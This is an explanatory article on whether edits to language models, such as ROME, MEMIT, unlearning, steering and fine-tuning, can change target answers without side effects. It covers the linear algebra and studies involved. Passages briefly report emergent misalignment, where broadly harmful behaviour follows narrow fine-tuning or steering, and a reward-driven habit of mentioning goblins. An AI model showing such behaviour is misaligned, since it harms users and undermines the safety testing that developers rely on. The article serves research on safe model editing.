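# Can a language model's behavior be changed on some inputs and left unchanged on all others?

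## What counts as leaving other inputs unaffected?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, to fit a large body of text. The finished model keeps what it learned, including mistakes and facts that later go out of date. Repeating the training to fix one of these usually costs far too much, so developers change the finished model instead. An edit is any deliberate change of this kind that is meant to alter the model's behavior on a chosen class of inputs, called the target inputs. On all other inputs, the model should behave as it did before.

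People edit models for different reasons, but all of them need behavior on other inputs to stay the same. A developer who corrects one outdated fact wants to change nothing else. A developer who removes knowledge of how to make a dangerous pathogen still wants the model to help with ordinary biology, though much of the underlying knowledge serves both purposes. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) makes it part of the goal that performance on tasks unrelated to the removed material must not suffer. Safety patches, which stop a model from complying with some kind of harmful request, have the same requirement. If a patch also changes behavior elsewhere, the safety tests that the developer ran beforehand no longer accurately describe the model.

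### One edit and the questions around it

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that gives Watts Humphrey's employer as the Illinois Institute of Technology. The edit changes this answer to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The target inputs are "Where does Watts Humphrey work?" and any rewording of it, such as "Who employs Watts Humphrey?"

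Some other answers should change along with the edited one. If Humphrey works at MIT, then he works in Massachusetts, and a model that still places him in Illinois is inconsistent. Researchers call such a change a ripple effect, and they disagree about how far these effects extend. The answer to "Where does Mike work?" should stay the same. Mike works at the Illinois Institute of Technology, as Humphrey did before the edit, so the two questions look alike and had the same answer, but nothing about Mike has changed. Answers to unrelated questions, such as which continent Mount Whillans is on, should also stay the same.

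Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, define the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose true answer the edit affects. If an edit makes Boris Johnson the British prime minister, its scope includes "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" and the true-or-false question of whether Theresa May is prime minister. The hard cases are near the boundary of the scope. A question inside it may take some reasoning to connect with the edit, while one outside it may differ from the target by a single name. For example, an edit to the classification of the ship USS Lawrence should not change the classification of USS Sumner. Mitchell and colleagues concede that the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous, so deciding whether an edit had side effects, meaning unwanted changes on other inputs, sometimes requires a judgment about what the edit implied.

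### How an edit reaches the output

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, describe the computation compactly. The model splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step adds information from earlier tokens, and a small network known as an MLP adds a further contribution computed at that token. For token $i$ at layer $l$,

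$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)},$$

where $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the MLP. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations, and they differ from input to input. The weights do not. A question about Humphrey and a question about Mount Whillans run through the same matrices, so whoever changes a matrix changes machinery that both of them use.

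Developers have four main ways of making an edit. One is weight editing, in which they compute a correction to a few matrices, usually to replace a single fact. The best-known method, ROME (Meng et al.), changes one MLP matrix in a middle layer so that the vector for the name of a person or thing retrieves the new fact instead of the old one.

Unlearning tries to remove a whole body of knowledge from a model. The developer collects a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and often a retain set, data on which the model should perform as well as before. A simple version trains the model to predict the forget set worse while still predicting the retain set well.

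Steering strengthens or weakens a behavior by adding a steering vector to the model's activations while it runs, without changing the weights. A common method, which *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes, computes this vector as the average difference between the activations on paired prompts.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, narrower dataset, such as examples of one task. It may adjust all the weights or only some. LoRA, a popular variant that uses fewer computing resources, freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small correction to add to them.

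The categories overlap (much unlearning is fine-tuning with an unusual objective), and Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, fit fine-tuning, LoRA and steering into one formula. Many steps inside a transformer have the form $Wh + b$: a matrix $W$ multiplies the incoming activation $h$, and a fixed vector $b$ comes on top. An edit replaces $W$ by $W + \Delta W$ and $b$ by $b + \Delta b$, so the output of that step moves by

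$$\Delta W\,h + \Delta b.$$

A steering vector consists only of $\Delta b$, so wherever the developer applies it, it adds the same shift for every input. A weight change adds $\Delta W\,h$, which depends on the activation $h$ and could be large for one input and tiny, or conceivably zero, for another. Weight changes could therefore be selective at the point where they are applied, which a plain steering vector can't be, although later layers may still respond differently to the same shift on different inputs.

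Researchers usually grade an edit on three properties. Efficacy is how often the edit produces the wanted behavior on the exact input it was made for. Generality is how often it also works on rewordings of that input. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that these may differ from the original in grammar, genre or even language. Locality, which much of the editing literature calls specificity, is the degree to which behavior on other inputs stays unchanged.

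An edit can easily achieve two of efficacy, generality and locality by giving up the third. A model that answers "MIT" to every question about anyone's employer has perfect efficacy and generality, while one that gives the new answer only to one exact string has perfect efficacy and locality but fails when somebody rephrases the question. Some edits lack both generality and locality. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL so that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, two of the older methods they compared produced models that placed Curie in medicine on some prompts and in physics on others. Those models also described Robert Millikan, a physicist the edit never mentioned, as a medical scientist.

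### Three strengths of the claim

Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, a review of links between language models and control theory, write down what a perfect edit would do. If $f$ is the original model, $f_e$ the edited one and $y_e$ the new answer, then

$$f_e(x) = \begin{cases} y_e & \text{for } x \text{ in the scope of the edit,} \\ f(x) & \text{for } x \text{ outside it.} \end{cases}$$

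"Unchanged" in the second line can refer to the probability distribution the model outputs, the one answer a user sees from it, or the one score a tester computes from it. The resulting claims differ greatly in strength.

The strongest claim is that the output distribution is identical on every other input. The usual yardstick is KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the original model gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$ and the edited model gives it $q(v)$, then

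$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A weaker claim is that the model still gives the same answer to every other input, perhaps with more or less confidence. Weaker again is the claim that average scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, have not moved. For a model that always outputs its most probable answer, each claim implies the next one down, and none implies the one above it.

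An invented example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a developer edits a model to place Humphrey at MIT, then runs a benchmark of four unrelated questions. Each question has two possible answers, and the model gives the more probable one.

| Question (correct answer) | Probability of correct answer before | Probability after | Model's answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does Mike work? (Illinois Institute of Technology) | 0.90 | 0.60 | right, still right | 0.226 |
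| What is the capital of Illinois? (Springfield) | 0.55 | 0.45 | right, now wrong | 0.020 |
| Which is older, MIT or the Illinois Institute of Technology? (MIT) | 0.45 | 0.55 | wrong, now right | 0.020 |
| Does ice float on water? (yes) | 0.98 | 0.98 | right, still right | 0 |

The model scores 75% both before and after the edit, so the weakest claim, that accuracy is unchanged, holds exactly. But two of the four answers changed, and three of the four distributions moved. The distribution for the question about Mike moved by far the most, though its answer stayed the same. The model was almost evenly split on the two answers that changed, so a small shift was enough to change them.

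The same cancellation occurs in real models. The clearest evidence comes from compression, in which engineers reduce the resources a model needs, for example by storing its weights at lower precision, and hope to leave its behavior unchanged. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared six such low-precision schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most about 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Their explanation for the balance between the two directions is that a model's correct answers tend to lead the runner-up by a wide margin and its incorrect answers by a narrow one, so a disturbance changes the incorrect ones more often. In one compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, 5.0% of the correct answers changed and 13.2% of the incorrect ones. With four options, a third or more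 of the wrong answers that change become correct.

Compression disturbs a model everywhere, and a targeted edit can also disturb it on unrelated inputs. Liu and colleagues wrote 2,000 facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that handles many facts at once, and tested the model on questions that the edits should not have affected. Two standard locality scores changed little, one falling from 89.3 to 87.7 and the other rising from 21.3 to 23.4. Yet the KL divergence from the original model was 0.43, and the two models agreed on the most probable next token for only 76.8% of the questions. Part of that disagreement may be phrasing, since starting an answer with "MIT" instead of "Massachusetts" changes the first token without changing the fact. The intermediate claim, unlike the strongest one, therefore requires deciding what counts as the same answer.

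Even when the KL divergence is small, several percent of tokens can change. If a disturbance shifts the scores behind the probabilities by a small amount $\epsilon$, the gap between the two leading tokens changes in proportion to $\epsilon$, but KL divergence grows only as $\epsilon^2$. The share of changed tokens should therefore grow roughly as the square root of the divergence. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, confirmed this approximately on 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. The ratio of the share of changed tokens to the square root of the divergence ranged from 0.13 to 0.565, depending on the model and the text. At a divergence of 0.01, between 1.3% and 5.7% of tokens would therefore change. Felicio did not test edits, and an edit that shifts the scores in one particular direction could behave differently.

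Average scores can also miss a change that anyone reading the outputs would notice. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, during which OpenAI unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. The Nerdy setting produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. No sharp drop in a test score revealed the habit, which developed gradually over several model generations as reports from employees accumulated.

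How strictly an edit must leave other inputs unaffected depends on its purpose. A developer who corrects an employer's name can probably accept small changes in the model's confidence on other inputs. For a safety patch, a small average change across other inputs is almost worthless as a guarantee, because a new and dangerous answer to one rare request barely changes the average.

### Why unrelated knowledge overlaps

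Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, have reasons to think that a model does not store each fact separately. If it did, none of the above would matter much. Their basic unit is the feature, a property of the input that the model represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard picture, in which each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and an activation vector is the sum of those directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

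A space can hold only as many mutually perpendicular (orthogonal) directions as it has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with colors in a plane. Red can take the direction (1, 0) and blue the direction (0, 1), but a third color has to overlap with at least one of them. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and according to the superposition hypothesis, language models do it on a large scale. If so, their features would be at best nearly orthogonal, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, and a single neuron would help encode several unrelated concepts. Overlapping features seldom interfere with each other because few features are present in any one input. But an edit along one feature's direction can still disturb the features that overlap with it.

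Entanglement is a broader term that covers any sharing of activations, directions or weights between two kinds of knowledge or behavior. Researchers long suspected that it causes side effects, and Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) ran a controlled test of this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six small models on the same English Wikipedia articles. They confined what the models learned from biology articles to a small reserved group of weights, for a share of the training steps that varied between models. The larger that share, the further the activations for biology separated from those for everything else. They then applied three unlearning methods to remove biology knowledge from each model.

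With two of the three unlearning methods, the least entangled models lost about a quarter as much performance on the articles they were supposed to retain as the most entangled model did, at an equal level of forgetting. With the third, they lost about three quarters as much, a difference within the noise. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the altered training may have changed more than entanglement. But the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, so the damage to other knowledge depended on how the model had stored it as well as on the method used to remove the target.

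## Can a change to shared weights be exactly local, even in principle?

An edit to a single weight matrix can change its output for one input and leave its outputs for a limited number of others exactly the same. But once the inputs to be preserved span the matrix's whole input space, any edit changes the output for at least one of them. A similar limit applies to ordinary training, but it depends on gradients rather than activations. A whole nonlinear network has more freedom, and the only published theorem that quantifies the limit proves less than its name suggests.

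### A matrix as a lookup memory

A matrix $W$ maps an input vector $k$ to an output vector $Wk$, so Meng and colleagues treat one matrix in a transformer's MLP as a memory that stores the value $Wk$ under the key $k$. To get the key for a ROME edit, they average the model's activations at the last token of the subject's name over about 50 passages that put different random words before the name. They then use optimization to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer.

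Before the edit, the matrix misses this value by the residual $r = v_* - Wk$. The edit has to add a matrix $\Delta W$ with $\Delta W\,k = r$. Many matrices would do. Each row of $\Delta W$ needs a certain inner product with $k$, and the shortest row that has it points along $k$, so the smallest possible change is

$$\Delta W = \frac{r\,k^\top}{k^\top k}.$$

This matrix has rank one, which means that its output is always a multiple of $r$. For any other key $k'$, the value moves by

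$$\Delta W\,k' = r\,\frac{k^\top k'}{k^\top k}.$$

The fraction is the overlap of the two keys, which is the cosine of the angle between them if both have length one. The output for a key perpendicular to $k$ doesn't change, and the output for a key identical to $k$ changes by the full residual.

An edit generalizes for the same reason that it has side effects. A reworded question about Humphrey gets the new answer because its key overlaps with the edited one, and a question about somebody else gets a wrong answer if its key overlaps too. *TANSAR* (Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about memories whose keys come from a language encoder, where related facts have similar keys by design.

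ROME uses a refined version of the plain edit. Put the keys to protect side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and look for the $\Delta W$ that moves their values least in total, as measured by the sum of squares $\|\Delta W K\|^2$, while still satisfying $\Delta W\,k = r$. With $C = KK^\top$ and a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$, the condition for a minimum is

$$\Delta W\,C = \Lambda\,k^\top, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta W = \Lambda\,k^\top C^{-1}.$$

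The requirement $\Delta W\,k = r$ then fixes $\Lambda = r/(k^\top C^{-1}k)$. Another key $k'$ moves by

$$\Delta W\,k' = r\,\frac{k^\top C^{-1}k'}{k^\top C^{-1}k}.$$

This is the earlier formula with a weighted overlap in place of the plain one. Meng and colleagues estimate $C$, the uncentered covariance of the keys, from Wikipedia text. Its inverse gives less weight to directions in which ordinary keys are large and more weight to directions they rarely use, so the edit acts mostly along the rare ones. This minimizes the total disturbance but doesn't limit the disturbance of any particular key.

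### Three keys in a plane

Suppose three keys of length one are $k_1=(1,0)$, $k_2=(0.6,0.8)$ and $k_3=(0.6,-0.8)$, and we edit the value stored under $k_1$. A rank-one edit has the form $r\,u^\top$, where $r$ is the residual and $u$ is a direction with $u^\top k_1=1$. It changes the value at any other key $k$ by $(u^\top k)\,r$.

| Edit | Direction $u$ | Shift at $k_1$ (target) | Shift at $k_2$ | Shift at $k_3$ |
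|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Constrained to spare $k_2$ | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Weighted, with $k_2$ nine times as common as $k_3$ | (1, −0.6) | 1 | 0.12 | 1.08 |

The plain edit shifts the values at both neighbors, $k_2$ and $k_3$, by 0.6 of the residual. To leave the value at $k_2$ unchanged, a developer needs a $u$ perpendicular to $k_2$. The only option is $(1,-0.75)$, which doubles the shift at $k_3$ to 1.2 of the residual, more than the shift the developer intended to make at the edited key. When $k_2$ is much more common than $k_3$ in the text used to compute $C$, ROME's formula has a similar but weaker effect, reducing the shift at $k_2$ and increasing the shift at $k_3$. If the two are equally common, the formula gives the plain edit.

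No edit that changes the value at $k_1$ can leave the values at both neighbors unchanged, because $k_2 + k_3 = 1.2\,k_1$. If the value at $k_1$ changes by $r$, the changes at $k_2$ and $k_3$ must add up to $1.2\,r$. In general, an edit can leave a set of keys unchanged if and only if the target key is not a weighted sum of them. In $d$ dimensions, every vector is a weighted sum of any $d$ linearly independent keys, so protecting $d$ such keys rules out every edit.

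Real models seem to be in that position. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, note that the keys collected from ordinary text typically span the whole space, which leaves no direction free for an edit. (AlphaEdit, a well-known editor that projects its changes away from existing knowledge, makes do with the directions that ordinary text uses least.)

The problem with $k_3$ also occurs in practice. Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, edited facts about 500 subjects in Ovis-U1-3B, a model that handles text and images. Some of the edits were protected, meaning that they had to avoid the main directions of the model's activations on encyclopedic text, which Yao chose so that it didn't overlap with the test. The original model got 75.0% of the unrelated test facts right. It got 20.0% after unprotected edits and only 12.5% after edits with protection alone,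 so protecting the chosen text reduced accuracy on facts outside it. Combining protection with covariance weighting did better than either alone, at 31.3%, but this was still less than half the original accuracy.

### Many small shifts

Two keys in a plane usually overlap substantially, but keys in large models tend to overlap much less because they have far more dimensions. The keys in Llama-3-8B have 14,336. Two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of $1/d$, so a typical overlap here is $1/\sqrt{14{,}336}$, or about 0.008. At that overlap, one plain edit would move the value of an unrelated fact by less than 1% of the residual.

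Many edits add up, but slowly if they are independent. Some shifts are positive and others negative, and the residuals point in different directions, so it is the squares of the shifts that add. After $n$ edits with residuals of equal length, the typical total is $\sqrt{n/d}$ residuals. For 2,000 edits that comes to

$$\sqrt{2{,}000/14{,}336} \approx 0.37.$$

An unrelated fact has now moved over a third as far as a deliberately edited one. This estimate depends heavily on the shifts being independent. If they all pointed in the same direction, they would add up to about 13 residuals.

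Real keys cluster, unlike random ones. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.04 between the keys of different subjects in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The paper calls such keys nearly orthogonal and concludes that covariance weighting is unnecessary for locality, which seems fair for a single edit. But over 2,000 plain edits, an overlap of 0.04 per edit adds up to about 1.8 residuals even if the residuals are independent, nearly five times the figure for random keys. And because 0.04 is an average of signed cosines, it suggests that most keys share a component, which covariance weighting is good at removing.

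Averages also hide the pairs of subjects with high overlap, which matter most. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) computed ROME's weighted overlap between the keys of 128 subjects in every layer of 11 models. Most values are close to zero, and they cluster more tightly there in larger models, but the distribution has heavy tails. In the first layer of GPT-J, the overlap between Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky was 1.00. An edit to that layer that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's.

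Hu and colleagues suspect that such pairs are closely related in meaning, and note that both men were native speakers of Russian. However, "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had an overlap of 1.00. If the keys come from the last token of the name, as in ROME, the overlap may instead arise because the names in each pair end alike and the first layer has incorporated little information from the earlier words. Either way, the overlap that determines the side effect need not match anything a developer would recognize as relatedness.

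Facts about the same subject have nearly identical keys, because the key represents the subject and not the relation. According to *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025), the cosine between two such keys in GPT-J is close to 1, and a second edit to the same subject makes the first much less likely to persist. When both edits are made in one batch, the matrix has to return two different values for nearly the same key, which *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) calls key collision.

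Covariance weighting helps against a common component, but it can also keep an edit from carrying over to rewordings of the same fact. Liu, Si and colleagues measured cosines of 0.88 to 0.92 between the keys of such rewordings, so with plain overlap, an edit to one wording would carry over to another nearly intact. The weighting stretches rare directions, and if two wordings differ along one of those, a small difference between keys becomes a large difference between values. When Liu, Si and colleagues edited several facts about one subject together, the average difference between values was 26.1 with the weighting and 17.4 without it. The edited answers could tolerate random disturbances of only about 23.3, so with the weighting, the average difference for reworded questions was too large.

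### The same overlap in gradient training

Fine-tuning and most unlearning don't solve for a matrix. They take many small steps along gradients, and a similar formula governs each step. Let $f(x)$ be one number that the model computes for an input $x$, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, and let $g(x)$ be its gradient, the list of how strongly $f(x)$ responds to each weight. A step of size $\eta$ along $g(x)$ increases $f(x)$. For another input $x'$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

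$$f(x')_{\text{after}} - f(x')_{\text{before}} \approx \eta\; g(x')^\top g(x).$$

The change at $x$ is $\eta\,\|g(x)\|^2$. Dividing the change at another input by this gives the overlap formula again, with gradients in place of keys. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight separately, which turns the inner product into a weighted one, much as $C^{-1}$ does in ROME.

The key overlap is in fact one factor of the gradient overlap. Within a single matrix, and for a single token, the gradient is $b\,k^\top$, where $k$ is the key and $b$ measures how $f$ responds to the matrix's output. The inner product of two such gradients is

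$$(b^\top b')\,(k^\top k').$$

A training step on one input leaves another unaffected if their keys are perpendicular or if their answers depend on perpendicular directions of the output. For a whole model, we add up these products over all matrices and all pairs of tokens, and the terms can reinforce or cancel each other.

Two facts about one subject illustrate the second factor. Their keys nearly coincide, yet Liu, Si and colleagues found cosines of only 0.04 to 0.08 between the update gradients for different relations, such as a company's chief executive and its headquarters. A very small step toward one new fact would therefore hardly disturb the other. But the edits in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* did disturb each other, because replacing an entire value is not a small step. The formula leaves out terms that grow with the square of the step, and those don't vanish when the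 gradients are perpendicular. Over a long fine-tuning run, the gradients also change as the weights do. Still, shared directions are one proposed explanation for emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behavior that sometimes appears after fine-tuning on a narrow, flawed task.

### Any finite list, and nothing beyond it

A model has billions of weights, so an edit may be able to meet many exact conditions at once. Suppose the model's output must stay exactly the same at $m$ listed places in some text. In Llama-3-8B, the output at each place depends on a final activation of 4,096 numbers, so the list imposes $4{,}096\,m$ conditions on about 8 billion weights. If the gradients of all these conditions and of the target answer are linearly independent, the implicit function theorem guarantees a continuous family of weight settings along which the target answer changes and every listed output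 stays exactly the same. By this count, the list could include almost two million tokens, or about twenty novels.

The guarantee covers only small changes to the target, though one can often follow the family further. Existence results for large changes come from research on memorization, some of which Adler and Shavit (2024) summarize in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Under suitable assumptions, a network can store $Q$ arbitrary input-output pairs with roughly $\sqrt{Q}$ neurons, but describing its weights takes a number of bits roughly proportional to $Q$. A large enough network can therefore give one new answer along with the old answers on any list of other inputs, but each entry uses up capacity. *MetaKE* (2026) similarly notes that over a long sequence of edits, protecting old knowledge and earlier edits may take up more and more of the available directions.

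None of this guarantees anything about an input that isn't on the list. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are more than $10^{25}$ possible five-token prompts. Two million conditions can't cover these prompts one by one, and the $k_3$ example shows that the list can make the outcome worse for an unlisted input.

What can protect unlisted inputs is some assumption about how they resemble the listed ones. Within one matrix this works perfectly for a limited class: if an edit leaves certain keys alone, it also leaves alone every weighted sum of them. For inputs outside that class, Yao proves a bound on average damage. The edit in question removes a set of directions from the activations and puts the average activation in their place. Let $s$ be the variance of ordinary activations along the removed directions, $t$ their total variance, and $L$ a constant that limits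 how sharply the loss downstream can bend. The expected increase in loss on ordinary inputs is then at most

$$\frac{L}{2}\,s + L\sqrt{t\,s}.$$

The result applies to more than a single matrix, because the later layers may be nonlinear as long as they are smooth. The bound on damage is zero only if ordinary activations don't vary at all along the removed directions. If they vary a little, the bound allows a little damage on average, and possibly a lot on a rare input.

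### The published impossibility theorem

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, states a stronger negative result, the Locality-Generalisation Impossibility. A $d \times d$ matrix stores $n$ features, each with a key $w_j$ of length about one and a value $v_j$. The ratio $\alpha = n/d$ is larger than 1, so the features are in superposition. Guo assumes that their keys are still nearly perpendicular: no two overlap by more than $c/\sqrt{d}$ for some constant $c$, and the squared overlaps of each key with all the others sum to at most $c^2\alpha$. Now change the value of feature $i$ from $v_i$ to $v_i'$. According to the theorem, the average shift of the other values is at least

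$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{d}}\,\|v_i'-v_i\|\left(1-\frac{1}{\alpha}\right).$$

From this Guo derives a budget for the number of edits before the accumulated shift exceeds a tolerance $\tau$, where $\eta$ is the typical size of one edit:

$$K^* = \frac{\tau\sqrt{d}}{c\,\eta\,(1-1/\alpha)}.$$

For Llama-2 7B, with $d=4{,}096$, $c\approx1.10$, $\eta\approx0.87$, $\alpha\approx2.1$ and $\tau=0.1$, the budget is about 13 edits. Guo advises retraining the model once the budget is used up.

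The proof starts with the plain edit, which shifts every other feature's value in proportion to that feature's overlap with feature $i$. It then adds a correction meant to cancel these shifts without affecting feature $i$. The correction has $d-1$ degrees of freedom in each row of the matrix and must meet $n-1$ conditions, one for each of the other features. With more features than dimensions, it can't meet them all, so a fraction of about $1-1/\alpha$ of the other features still have some interference.

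"Generalisation" in the theorem's name means only that the matrix returns the new value for one exact key, which is efficacy and not generality.

The stated bound also doesn't follow from the stated assumptions. The assumptions only limit the overlaps from above, but the conclusion needs the overlaps to be large enough. For example, the assumptions allow one key to be exactly perpendicular to all the others, which crowd together in the remaining $d-1$ dimensions. The plain edit to that one feature then disturbs nothing, although the theorem requires a positive shift. Part of the problem is that the assumption uses the constant $c$ as an upper limit, estimated at 1.10, while the proof treats it as a typical size, which for random keys would be 0.80. The proof also assumes, without showing it, that the features left over keep at least their original interference after the correction.

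The central idea still holds on average over the choice of feature to edit. Abdulla and colleagues prove that, however an encoder places the keys, the number of associations $n$ that a memory of this kind can hold is at most $d(1+\varepsilon^2)$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the mean squared interference. Equivalently, the mean squared interference is at least $\alpha - 1$, where $\alpha = n/d$.

A similar limit holds for even the best possible edits. Let $C$ be the sum of $w_jw_j^\top$ over all $n$ keys, and let $h_i = w_i^\top C^{-1}w_i$. By the formula behind ROME, the edit to feature $i$ that disturbs the memory least causes a total squared shift of $\|r\|^2/h_i$, of which $\|r\|^2$ is the intended change. The $n$ numbers $h_i$ add up to $d$, so their average is $1/\alpha$ and the average of $1/h_i$ is at least $\alpha$. The unwanted part is therefore at least $(\alpha-1)\|r\|^2$ on average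 over the features one might edit. In the three-key example, $\alpha$ is 1.5, so this lower limit is $0.5\|r\|^2$, and the best possible edits average $0.51\|r\|^2$.

In a linear memory with more features than dimensions, edits can't be perfectly local for every stored feature. But the unavoidable shift is small. With Guo's figures for Llama-2 7B, the root-mean-square shift across all the other features is about 1.1% of the residual. Although values inside the layer can't all stay identical, the model's answers still can, since most don't change under a shift of that size.

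More superposition would hardly make a single edit worse. Guo's estimate of 2.1 features per dimension looks low. Adler and Shavit mention that researchers identified about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and those researchers thought the true number might be orders of magnitude higher. But $1-1/\alpha$ can't exceed 1, so even with unlimited features, the budget under Guo's formula would only fall from 13 edits to about 7.

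### Is the limit really 13 edits?

The argument for the budget is much weaker than the argument for the impossibility. Guo treats the edits as independent and notes that the variance of the total shift grows in proportion to their number $K$. The typical total shift should then grow as $\sqrt{K}$, as it did in the calculation for random keys. But the formula for $K^*$ adds the shifts as if they all pointed in the same direction. With Guo's variance formula and constants, the total shift would reach the tolerance after about 85 edits, and the budget would grow with $d$ instead of $\sqrt{d}$. The proof also uses Markov's inequality, which only limits how likely a quantity is to be large, so it can't show that the shift must exceed a tolerance.

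For ROME, Guo's measurements do fit the formula. The predicted budgets for four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2 7B, were 4.7, 6.2, 9.1 and 12.8 edits, and the observed budgets were 5, 6, 9 and 13. In Llama-2 7B, ROME's retention of 5,000 unrelated trivia facts fell from 99.1% after one edit to 90.8% after ten and 58.1% after fifty. This loss of nearly one percentage point per edit is closer to proportional to the number of edits than to its square root, so ROME's shifts may well be more aligned than independent shifts would be.

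But this supports the formula more as a rule of thumb for ROME than as a law. The tolerance of 0.1 was calibrated against the same kind of retention test, and values between 0.05 and 0.15 would put the budget anywhere from 6 to 19 edits. The formula's width of 4,096 is also questionable, because ROME's keys in Llama-2 7B lie in the MLP's hidden layer, which has 11,008 dimensions. For MEMIT, which spread each change over three layers, the formula predicted 38 edits, but retention had already fallen to 90.4% after 15 and 83.7% after 25.

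Guo presents the edit budget as a consequence of how models pack features, which would constrain future methods too. Other editing methods have gone far past this budget. Liu, Liu and Li report that their method remained effective after 10,000 successive edits in three models. It changes five or six layers, so Guo's rule of multiplying by the number of layers would allow roughly 65 to 80 edits. Guo's derivation assumes independent edits, while their method takes earlier edits into account. Their result doesn't contradict the limit on exact locality, because they measured effectiveness by average scores, not by whether outputs stayed unchanged.

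### What changes in a nonlinear model

The proof applies to a memory that is linear from key to value, and Guo lists the nonlinear case as an open problem. No matrix can change the value at $k_1$ and leave the values at both $k_2$ and $k_3$ unchanged, but a single added neuron that stays at zero until the first coordinate passes 0.9 can. This is why the proof does not apply to designs with gates.

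Many current models use smooth activation functions. If such a model has no hard switches, its outputs are analytic functions of its input vectors, meaning that a power series describes them around every point. Two analytic functions that agree throughout some region, however small, agree everywhere. So an edit that changes the model's output anywhere also changes it somewhere in every region of the input space.

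Real prompts, though, are separate points rather than a continuous region, and a length limit makes their number finite. An edited model could in principle match the original on every prompt except the target inputs, and no theorem here rules that out. But each prompt would add its own set of conditions for the weights to satisfy, and there are vastly more prompts than weights.

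## How far does an edit to one fact spread to unrelated facts?

A single edit made with a good method leaves most neighboring facts intact, though occasionally one edit breaks the whole model. Hundreds or thousands of edits often severely damage the model's behavior on other inputs, and the usual tests can miss this damage.

### Finding a fact and overwriting it

ROME and MEMIT are locate-then-edit methods, which look for the place where a model recalls a fact and then change the weights there. To find the place, Meng and colleagues use causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle" and they record every activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the model usually no longer gives the right answer. In the third run, they add the noise again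 but restore the clean activation at one token and one layer, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns. An activation that restores much of that probability presumably carries the fact.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP contributions at that token recovered 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name. ROME therefore takes its key from that token and edits a middle layer.

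ROME finds the target value by using gradient descent to adjust the MLP's output at that token, with the weights frozen. The objective rewards the new answer and penalizes any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", to preserve the model's information about what kind of thing the subject is. ROME then uses the rank-one formula to write the target value into the matrix.

To test whether an edit affects unrelated facts, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts to write into a model. Each comes with prompts about "neighbors", other subjects that share the original answer. For an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, the neighbors are other things in Seattle. The neighborhood score is the percentage of these prompts for which the model still gives Seattle a higher probability than Paris. A single ROME edit lowered this score from 78.1 to 75.4 in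 GPT-2 XL and from 83.0 to 78.9 in GPT-J. Plain fine-tuning of one layer lowered GPT-J's score to 10.3.

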